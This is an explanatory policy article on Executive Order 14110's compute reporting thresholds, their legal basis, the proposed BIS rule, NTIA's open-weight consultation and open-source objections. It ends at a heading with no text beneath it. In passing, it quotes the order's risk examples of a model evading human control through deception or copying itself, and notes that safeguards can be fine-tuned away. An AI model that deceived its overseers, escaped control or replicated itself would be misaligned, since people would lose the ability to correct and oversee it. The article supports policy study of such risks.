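# Executive Order 14110's Compute Reporting Thresholds and Open-Weight AI Developers

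## What the order required and how its two thresholds worked

Executive Order 14110 was President Joe Biden's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of its provisions assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also affected private companies. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. The reporting threshold for a model was more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, and the threshold for a cluster was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second.

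These models are essentially long lists of numbers called weights. A program combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. During training, computers run the model on large amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can also change it, usually by training it a little more (fine-tuning). Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others post them for the public to download. The developer cannot take back this kind of release, called an open-weight release, once copies have spread.

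Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. This makes it a convenient, though crude, trigger for reporting.

### What companies had to report

The order, as printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to, had to inform the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

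- current and planned work to train, develop or produce such models, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process
- who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what measures protected them
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or behave harmfully, and what the company had done in response

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. This interim clause did not require new tests, and there was no pass mark. A developer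 had to report alarming results to the government, but nothing in section 4.2 then stopped the developer from publishing the weights.

The cluster reporting duty covered more kinds of parties than the model reporting duty but required less information. Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power, but not what they used it for.

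Section 4.2(c) separately directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. This duty rested on emergency economic powers. In the interim, it applied only to models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster that met the order's reporting threshold.

Section 4.6 covered open-weight release and called for a public consultation and a report to the President. The order placed no rules on publishing weights.

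### The model threshold

Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, section 4.2(b) set the interim threshold for models at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

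The standard estimate of training compute for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split their text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each weight by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. On this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 42 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters does so after about 17 trillion.

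The count depends on treating a multiply-and-add as two operations, an industry convention that the order did not explicitly adopt. The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so read literally, even copying a number might count. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the reporting, specified in a note to its draft regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024), that one multiply-accumulate computation counts as two operations. Counting each pair as one would in effect have doubled the threshold.

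### Whether the definition mattered too

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model without any compute figure. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), contains at least tens of billions of parameters and applies across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition, which matters for open weights because people who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards.

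There is a fair textual case that a model above 10^26 operations also had to meet this definition. The duties in section 4.2(a) apply to developers of potential dual-use foundation models, every item they must report concerns such models, and 4.2(b) refers back to "these reporting requirements". On that reading, a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a weather model would not have had to report it.

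It seems more likely that the compute threshold alone determined which models were covered, at least for the interim period. Section 4.2(b) required compliance for "any model" above the threshold. If models also had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, the 10^23 threshold for biological models would have covered almost no models, because a model trained mainly on protein sequences hardly has broad training data or applies across a wide range of contexts. The word "potential" in 4.2(a) can reconcile the two passages if it means that enough compute made a model a potential dual-use foundation model, whatever it later proved able to do. Developers also had to report planned training, when they could not yet know whether a model would have dangerous capabilities.

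BIS did not clear this up. The preamble to its 2024 draft said the requirements "are intended to apply to dual-use foundation models" that meet the technical conditions, but the operative text covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Under that text, the weather-model company would have had to send a notice, though most of the follow-up questions would have concerned a kind of model it did not have. This discrepancy probably mattered little in practice, because anyone using that much compute in 2024 was almost certainly building a general-purpose model. It was clearer that a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^26 operations did not trigger an interim report, even if it met every part of the definition.

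### The cluster threshold in chips and days

A cluster had to meet three conditions. Its machines had to be in a single datacenter. They had to be "transitively" connected by a network of over 100 gigabits per second, which meant that two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links joined them through other machines. Together, they had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

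A cluster just large enough to be reportable could train a reportable model in roughly a month. At its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, it would complete 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training never reaches that maximum, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, a plausible figure for a large run, the same job would take about 29 days, and reaching the biological threshold would take less than an hour.

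Converting the speed into hardware takes one more number. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in its main datacenter version, for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Dividing 10^20 by that figure gives about 101,000 chips. But the order named no numerical precision, meaning the number of bits that the computer uses to store each value, and the same chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises a doubled peak for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the weights involved are zero. The number of chips in a reportable cluster depends on which peak one uses:

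| Peak speed used for the H100 | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s was either well under the threshold or well over it, depending on which speed figure was used for the chip, and the order did not specify one. Because the test was "theoretical maximum" capacity, a literal reading could at least support the faster figures. The model threshold did not have this problem in the same way, because it counted operations performed rather than machine speed, so an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each counted once.

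A developer could also train a reportable model without a reportable cluster. Over 90 days, again at 40% utilization and dense 16-bit arithmetic, about 32,500 H100s are enough to reach 10^26 operations. That developer would have to report the model but, on the 16-bit count, not the cluster. Conversely, a company that owned 110,000 such chips in one building and rented them out for other work had to report the cluster even if it never trained a model.

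### The legal basis

An executive order cannot require private companies to hand over information unless a statute authorizes it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry toward military needs. Title I of the Act lets the President put defense contracts ahead of others, Title III allows subsidies and loans for production, and Title VII contains various other powers, including section 705 on gathering information. Section 4.2 of the order does not specify which DPA provision it invokes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), identified section 705 as the likely one, and BIS confirmed this in its 2024 draft.

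Section 705 gives the President broad authority to obtain information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This authority expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS has long used it to survey particular industries.

Opposition surfaced before the first reports were due. Republican senator Mike Rounds told reporters that "there's not a national emergency" on AI (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order*, 2024). The administration answered that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the Act. At a House hearing in March 2024, technology-policy analyst Neil Chilson testified that the President lacked authority to impose these obligations on private companies, and that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks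 unrelated to production (The Washington Times, 2024).

Rounds's objection is weak as law, since section 705 of the Act does not depend on an emergency. Another objection at the time, that the Act concerns production and not restriction, does not apply to the order's section 4.2, which restricted nothing. LawAI judged both arguments "legally dubious" but was less comfortable with how the government was using the power. Earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas this reporting had no end date. President George H. W. Bush had objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, as an inappropriate intrusion on the people who own and work in American businesses.

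Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a Mercatus Center brief, made the fullest case against the order. Mehra conceded that section 705 of the Defense Production Act, as worded, would give the President wide discretion, but argued that it covers only information that serves the Act's purpose of supplying goods and services critical to defense. Presidents had used the Act to address shortages of physical goods, from minerals to ventilators, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find sweeping powers in statutes that do not clearly grant them. An essay in Lawfare likewise argued that Title VII was intended to play a marginal role in the Act, and that using it to govern frontier AI conflicts with that intent.

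Mehra's brief is partly wrong about the purpose of the reporting duty. It relies on the order's general aims, such as labeling AI content and reducing bias, which come from sections 1 and 2. Section 4.2(a) has its own purpose clause, about the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The harder question is whether the information Commerce wanted serves that purpose. In its 2024 draft, BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many firms could make advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for defense use, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. Those questions fit easily within an industrial survey. Test results on biological weapons are connected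 to the purpose less directly, through the need to prepare the defense industry for what adversaries might do with the models, and a court would have had to examine that connection most closely.

No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting requirement. LawAI knew of no lawsuit when it wrote in July 2024, and the order was revoked six months later. The order still has some value as precedent. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, observed that Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that it does not apply to AI at all. However, Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which can compel performance, while Biden's order relied on section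 705, which can compel only information.

The power is also temporary. Section 705 is not among the few provisions that *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists as outlasting the Act's expiry date. Congress has lately renewed the Act for months at a time, and *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that it was due to expire in December 2026.

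### The survey and the proposed rule

BIS began collecting reports on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It published neither the questions nor a regulation at the time. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) publicly reported the requirement on 29 January. Only in September did the law firm Mayer Brown infer, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), that White House statements from January had referred to this survey. By then BIS was calling it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

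The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have turned this one-off exercise into a regular reporting system, with its own definitions of who was covered and what counted as training. A company above either threshold, or planning to cross one within six months, would email BIS a notice each quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The April notice, for example, would cover everything planned up to 15 October. The notice could be brief. BIS would then send questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2(a) and any other matter of national security concern. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

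A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters, or nearly two years, before it could stop reporting. Mayer Brown noted that failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The answers would have been confidential, because the DPA bars the government from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Another law firm, Steptoe, pointed out that BIS could only have collected the data and would have gained no power to make a company do anything about the subjects it asked about.

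The draft kept the model threshold at 10^26 and moved biological models to a separate survey. It changed the cluster test more, raising the required network speed from over 100 to over 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that the machines sit in a single datacenter. The higher speed would have exempted some clusters, but a company that linked several sites with fast enough connections would have had to add their capacity together, so Mayer Brown's description of the result as a higher threshold is only partly right. BIS also specified that capacity meant speed "without sparsity", which removes the two sparse rows from the table above. It still didn't specify a precision, so the threshold for a cluster of H100s could have been about 101,000 chips or about half that number.

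## Who had to report, and what publishing the weights changed

A developer had to report if it trained a very large model or held a very large computing cluster. Planning to publish the weights neither exempted the developer nor added to what it had to report. The day after Biden signed the order, the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani (2023) pointed out in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that the order had no carve-out for open or non-commercial models and no licensing requirement. Section 4.2 did not require a developer to announce a release in advance or wait for a reply.

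The duty to report on a model also applied only to its developer. A website that hosted the weights, or a business that downloaded and ran them, had nothing to report unless it owned a large enough computing cluster.

### From planning to release

Take a US developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from September to early December, tests it through January and posts the weights on 1 February. The order set no calendar for reports, but under the quarterly schedule in the proposed rule the dates would have run like this:

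| Date | What the developer is doing | What it owes BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Planning to start in September | Notice of the planned run, then answers to BIS's questions |
| 15 July | Still planning | Another notice, and answers to any new questions |
| 15 October | Training | Another notice, and answers that now concern real weights |
| 15 January | Red-teaming the finished model | Another notice, and answers that include test results |
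| 1 February | Publishing the weights | Nothing |
| 15 April | Planning no further large runs | A statement that it has nothing to report, the first of seven |

In April the developer could report only its plans and how it meant to secure the training. By October its servers stored partly trained weights, so it could report who owned them, who held them and how it protected them. It could not report the finished model's red-team results, or anything it had done to improve them, until the new year.

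BIS might well have received those results after the developer released the model, without the developer breaking any rule. If BIS had sent its January questions on the 25th, the 30-day limit would have made the answers due by 24 February, more than three weeks after the release.

The question about protecting the weights no longer matters once they become public on 1 February, because there is nothing left to steal. The accurate answer to who possesses them is then that anyone can have them. Before that date, it was fair to ask an open-weight developer how it protected the weights, since a thief who took them in December would have had the model weeks before everyone else, possibly in a version without its safety training. The question about protecting the training process still matters after release, because every download would carry the effects of any sabotage during training.

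Red-team results matter more when a developer cannot take a model back, but they also describe such a model less completely. The order commissioned a report on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that a company selling access to a model can moderate what users send to it, but such measures do not work reliably once people have the weights, because they can fine-tune the safeguards away and share the result. A reported 99% refusal rate on dangerous requests would therefore have been little evidence of how altered copies behave. The order did not require developers to test a version without safeguards.

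### Whom the proposed rule would have covered

The order placed the duty to report on models on "companies" and left the word undefined. The proposed rule in the Federal Register placed both duties on any "covered U.S. person", which meant:

- an individual US citizen or lawful permanent resident
- an entity organized under the law of the United States or of any jurisdiction within it, including its foreign branches
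- any individual located in the United States

The rule would have covered a US company's London laboratory and a French company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, but not the French company itself.

BIS defined "company" broadly to include corporations, partnerships, associations and "any other organized group of persons", whether or not they sought a profit. It gave academic institutions and research centers as examples, and added any group of people "organized in some manner". Neither non-profits that trained models to give them away nor informal collectives were exempt, though the draft did not settle who would file for a group with no legal owner.

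"Training" meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. BIS expressly included fine-tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers.

These definitions covered many kinds of people and activity, but because of the compute thresholds, very few of those covered had to report anything. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies.

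### Five cases

**Llama 3.1 405B.** Meta published the weights of this model in July 2024, while the order was in force. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is also Meta's own figure and 38% of the threshold. It leaves out the later fine-tuning, but that would have had to use over one and a half times as much compute as the main training to push the total past 10^26. So Meta did not owe a report on this model, though it may have owed one on any larger model that it was planning.

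Meta could have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations with the hardware it had. It reported about 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 H100 chips. At that speed, the main training would take about 67 days without interruption, and reaching the threshold would take about 177.

Those chips belonged to a Meta cluster of about 24,000 H100s in one datacenter building, connected by 400-gigabit links. The cluster therefore met the location and network conditions in both the order and the proposed rule. But its theoretical maximum speed was about 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, a quarter of the threshold. Even at the chip's highest advertised speed, which is for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, the total is about 9.7 × 10^19, still just below the threshold.

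A developer with a little over 100,000 H100s in one datacenter would have owed a cluster report however its computing capacity was counted, even if it published every model it trained and used fewer than 10^26 operations to train each one. An open-weight developer that rented its chips would probably have owed no cluster report, because that duty fell on whoever held the machines.

Suppose someone publishes a model with a trillion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a US company fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of its own documents. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 reporting threshold.

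The company's duty to report depends on whether the threshold applies to the model or to a single training run. The order, as published in the Federal Register, applied to "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, that includes the fine-tuned model, because it still contains the results of the original training, and a company that changes a model's weights is arguably developing a model. The proposed rule applied to conducting "any AI model training run using" more than 10^26 operations. Under that wording only the company's own run counts, and it is far too small. The proposed rule does cover fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning run would have to exceed 10^26 operations by itself, which for this model would take nearly 17 trillion tokens.

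The narrower reading also makes more sense for the order. The literal reading could have covered every business that adapted such a model, and most of them could not have answered questions about how someone else had trained it. Narayanan and colleagues assumed that fine-tuned versions would not need registering. They considered this a limitation of the scheme, since cheap fine-tuning can produce a model that behaves very differently from the original. The problem was hypothetical when they were writing, because all open models were well below the threshold. As late as September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

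The proposed wording defined a training run as "any process" of learning from data but did not explain when successive stages form one process. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the main training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might therefore have argued that neither run exceeded 10^26. Under the order's wording, the developer would have had to add them together.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists Kimi K2 at a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of the network's many parts process any given token. When researchers estimate compute for such models, as in *ÜberWeb* (2026), they count only the active parameters because the others do no arithmetic.

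*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) gives about 15 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2.5, a model of the same size from January 2026. That implies roughly 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the model would still fall below the threshold. Mistakenly using all trillion parameters in the calculation would give 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

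Moonshot would not have had to report in any case because, as a foreign company, it was not a covered U.S. person. Its model, Kimi K2.5, was also well below the interim threshold in the order's separate rules on foreign customers of U.S. cloud providers. The model appeared a year after Trump revoked the order, so it illustrates only what the order's wording covered. Under that wording, a capable open-weight model from abroad could have become available to every American without anyone having to report to BIS.

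A developer that trained a model above the threshold, kept the weights private for a year and then posted them would have owed its main reports a year or more before the release. Whether it also had to tell the government that the weights were now public is less clear. Under the order it probably did, since the duty was ongoing and possession of the weights was one of the subjects to be reported. The proposed rule was inconsistent. Its preamble said a company could stop reporting after seven quarters without "additions, updates, or changes" to its last report, and a release in the fourth of those quarters would surely be a change. The operative text required only a statement that the company had no "applicable activities", which meant large training runs and large clusters. Neither version required the developer to report the release in advance.

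### The consultation on open weights

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with publishing weights. It said that widely available weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the President. The consultation had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning published models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research (including safety research), and possible voluntary, regulatory and international measures.

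NTIA ran the consultation. It asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report on 30 July. Its central idea was marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what would exist anyway. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for dual-use foundation models with open weights than for those with closed weights.
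2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

The third condition exists because a restriction can affect only models that are still unpublished, so the useful comparison is between the next release and what people can already download. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models did not by itself make it wise to distribute an unsafe model.

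NTIA applied the test to biological weapons. It accepted that open weights could help people without expertise, who could fine-tune a model on specialist data and share it without the developer's knowledge. But it found that in mid-2024 no model, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than information already on the internet, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It thought future models might be different, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected biological data.

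NTIA chose to monitor open weights rather than restrict them, leave them alone or actively promote them. It concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at the time nor ruled out needing them later. A ban would also have cut off much of the research that could settle the question. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) advised the government to "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems". It wanted agencies to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act if a risk crossed its threshold.

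The government could act without restricting weights. In an appendix, NTIA sketched an illustrative decision grid for the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon, based on how much training the person would need and how easily they could buy the materials. Under the grid, if a person with a specialized master's degree could make the weapon with materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials.

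Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so monitoring may not prove that an open-weight release is dangerous until after it happens. NTIA's answer was to watch closed models, which usually acquire new abilities first. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If closed models began to give real help with biological weapons and open ones typically followed a year later, the government would have about a year to decide how to respond.

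### How reports on training could have helped

A note in NTIA's report cites the reports required by section 4.2(a), including the red-team results, as a step toward the evidence NTIA wanted. Developers of the largest closed models would have told BIS about training runs up to six months ahead, and later about any dangerous abilities they had found, possibly before the models went on sale. Officials could then have used the developer's own tests as the start of the runway, the time before open models might catch up. An open-weight developer planning a run above 10^26 operations would also have told officials when the run might end.

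The reports would have been much better at showing when a closed model first gained an ability than when an open-weight model matched it, because an open-weight model can match an older closed one with less compute than the threshold. Meta's paper describes Llama 3.1 405B as on par across a variety of tasks with leading models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about 16 months earlier. On some benchmarks, Meta's model also came close to GPT-4o, then two months old, so the length of the lag depends heavily on which ability one measures. Meta trained the model with 38% of the threshold compute, so it did not trigger a model report. BIS could have downloaded the model to learn about its abilities, but only once everyone else could download it too.

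NTIA also recommended two measures that went beyond developers' accounts of their own tests, neither of which Section 4.2 provided for. It advised the government to encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, particularly those more capable than the best open ones, and to require these audits where it had the authority. It also advised the government to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights were published.

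## The objections of open-source advocates and the answers to them

Open-source advocates began attacking the order within days, although it put no limits on publishing weights. Some objected to the reporting duty, questioning whom it covered, how a project without an owner could comply, and whether compute was a sensible trigger. Others objected to licensing and export controls on weights, which the order did not contain but they expected to follow. Critics often raised both objections at once, and an answer to one may not address the other.

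### A definition that could catch small companies

On 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent him a letter objecting that its definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and would catch small companies. The signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding start-up Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Tobi Lütke of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the programmer John Carmack. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

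A general-purpose model below 10^26 operations triggered no interim report, even if it met the definition. This objection assumes instead that the definition determined who had to report. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same assumption in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, writing that every existing model already fitted the definition. He exaggerated, since the definition required tens of billions of parameters, but its test of whether someone could easily modify a model to be dangerous was elastic. The definition's breadth mattered mainly for the future, because Commerce could have lowered the threshold and brought in many more companies.

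The objection also assumes that the burden of reporting would be enough to hurt a small company. An investor at In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, told a conference that start-ups feared this (The Washington Times, 2024). In its draft rule in the Federal Register, BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Divided among 15 companies, the work comes to about 333 hours each per year, or two months of one person's time.

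Training a reportable model costs far more than reporting it. At 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Even if BIS had underestimated the paperwork tenfold and each hour of it cost $200, reporting would have added only about half a percent to that cost. In its analysis, BIS treated a small business as one with at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, so a single reportable run would have cost such a business about three years of revenue. A start-up with few staff and wealthy investors could cross the threshold, but it could also afford the reporting.

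Narayanan and colleagues, who generally favor openness, wrote that the registry was "not a deal breaker" for open models. But they thought that if reporting proved burdensome, some developers might train just below 10^26 operations to avoid it, leaving the largest models to companies that didn't mind the rules.

In a 2024 op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, Andreessen Horowitz investors argued that big companies can safely praise open models because they know regulation will begin to apply just when an open model becomes a competitive threat. A compute threshold does work roughly like that, but it would normally apply to the leading companies first. An open-weight challenger that crossed it would have to file a report but could still publish its model. The argument is much more convincing against rules that can stop a release.

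The small-company argument mostly fails as an objection to the reporting duty of 2023 and 2024, because hardly any start-ups without a lawyer on staff were training models with 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) still repeated the argument in its later recommendations for the Trump administration's AI action plan, where it correctly wrote that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff and that reporting requirements are a competitive threat to them.

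### Projects without an owner

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, raised a harder case in its comments on the proposed rule, in which an American developer contributes to a large open-source AI project in their free time and the project later crosses the threshold. The developer may not know who started the project, where those people are, or what they plan to do next, and has no control over any of it. Mozilla asked what BIS would require of this person. It also asked when an idea becomes a "planned" activity, since people in an open project may discuss a huge training run long before anyone has the money for it.

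The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* pointed to the questions about "ownership and possession" of the weights. In a collaborative project, it is often unclear who owns or possesses the model. The Center feared that having to track this would burden informal contributors and discourage participation.

Nobody faced this problem in 2024, because no volunteer project was near 10^26 operations. Even Meta had not reached that level with its largest published model. The legal uncertainty was real, though, and would still need to be resolved if a project grew that large.

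Mozilla's contributor would probably have had a good defense. The draft rule put the duty to report on a person "conducting" a training run, and someone who fixes a bug in the code is not doing that. It is less clear whether the duty covered someone who lends chips to a run spread across many people's machines, because the draft did not settle who should file for an informal group. BIS could have solved most of this by placing the duty on whoever operates the training run. Without that change, because the penalties included prison, a cautious volunteer might have left a growing project well before it reached the threshold.

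The Center's point about ownership is weaker. BIS wanted to know who owned the weights, but it did not require a model to have a clear owner before it could be trained or published. A project could have answered truthfully that nobody in particular owned the weights.

### Compute as a measure of risk

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the threshold was too difficult to enforce, according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). But compute does not seem harder to police than the alternatives. A developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and a cloud provider can check the total without seeing the model. There is no standard way of counting compute, but that matters only for a developer close to the threshold.

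Sara Hooker, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, made a more serious objection in a July 2024 paper on the limits of compute thresholds. Hooker considered fixed thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the paper. The Center for Data Innovation cited Hooker when it asked BIS to base reporting on a model's performance instead, arguing that some models that use a lot of compute may be harmless and some that use less may be dangerous.

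NTIA gave what looks like a perfect example. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms its older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on a number of benchmarks. But this is evidence against counting parameters, which is how NTIA used it. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion, so the usual estimate gives

- Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations
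- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 operations

The two models used nearly the same compute, so the example undermines the "tens of billions of parameters" criterion in the order's definition much more than the 10^26 threshold.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, answered Hooker directly. They conceded that compute is a crude proxy for a model's abilities and a cruder one for its risks. But they argued that regulators should use it only as an initial filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look, and should test the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. Compute works as a filter partly because it tracks cost, which spares smaller developers. The Center's alternative cannot replace that filter, because BIS wanted notice before training, when there is no model to test.

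*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also accepts compute thresholds as a trigger for scrutiny but rejects them as a basis for high-stakes decisions. LawAI later called them an excellent initial filter to combine with capability tests. The order used its threshold in roughly this way, to decide which developers had to report to the government.

But a filter can also fail by letting dangerous models through, and evidence since Heim and Koessler's paper has weakened their case on this point. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks.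 By DeepSeek's account, that extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as the original training. DeepSeek did not have to report to BIS because it is a Chinese company, but an American company could have used the same methods and stayed just as far below the threshold.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training usually adds about 1% to the compute. They also reported that improvements after the main run can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An improved model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore match an unimproved model trained with 10^26. However, the developer of the larger model can make the same improvements, so compute may still indicate fairly well which of this year's models will be most capable, even as a fixed threshold becomes a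 poor measure of what a model can do.

Two other techniques weaken the threshold. The first is to let a model work longer on each problem, which can improve its answers without adding to its training compute. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this on their own machines. The second is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefits from the compute used to train it. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy a US model when it built Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) ranked among the most capable models anywhere after its release in July. Moonshot denies this, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* noted. K3 is not clear evidence of what distillation can do below the threshold, because the accusation is disputed and the model's training may have used more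 than 10^26 operations.

Hooker was right that falling below the threshold does not make a model safe, but Heim and Koessler were also right that compute is a practical way to choose which developers to question first. The Commerce Department could have acted on both points by keeping the threshold for advance notice and adding capability tests for models below it.

### A fixed number in a growing industry

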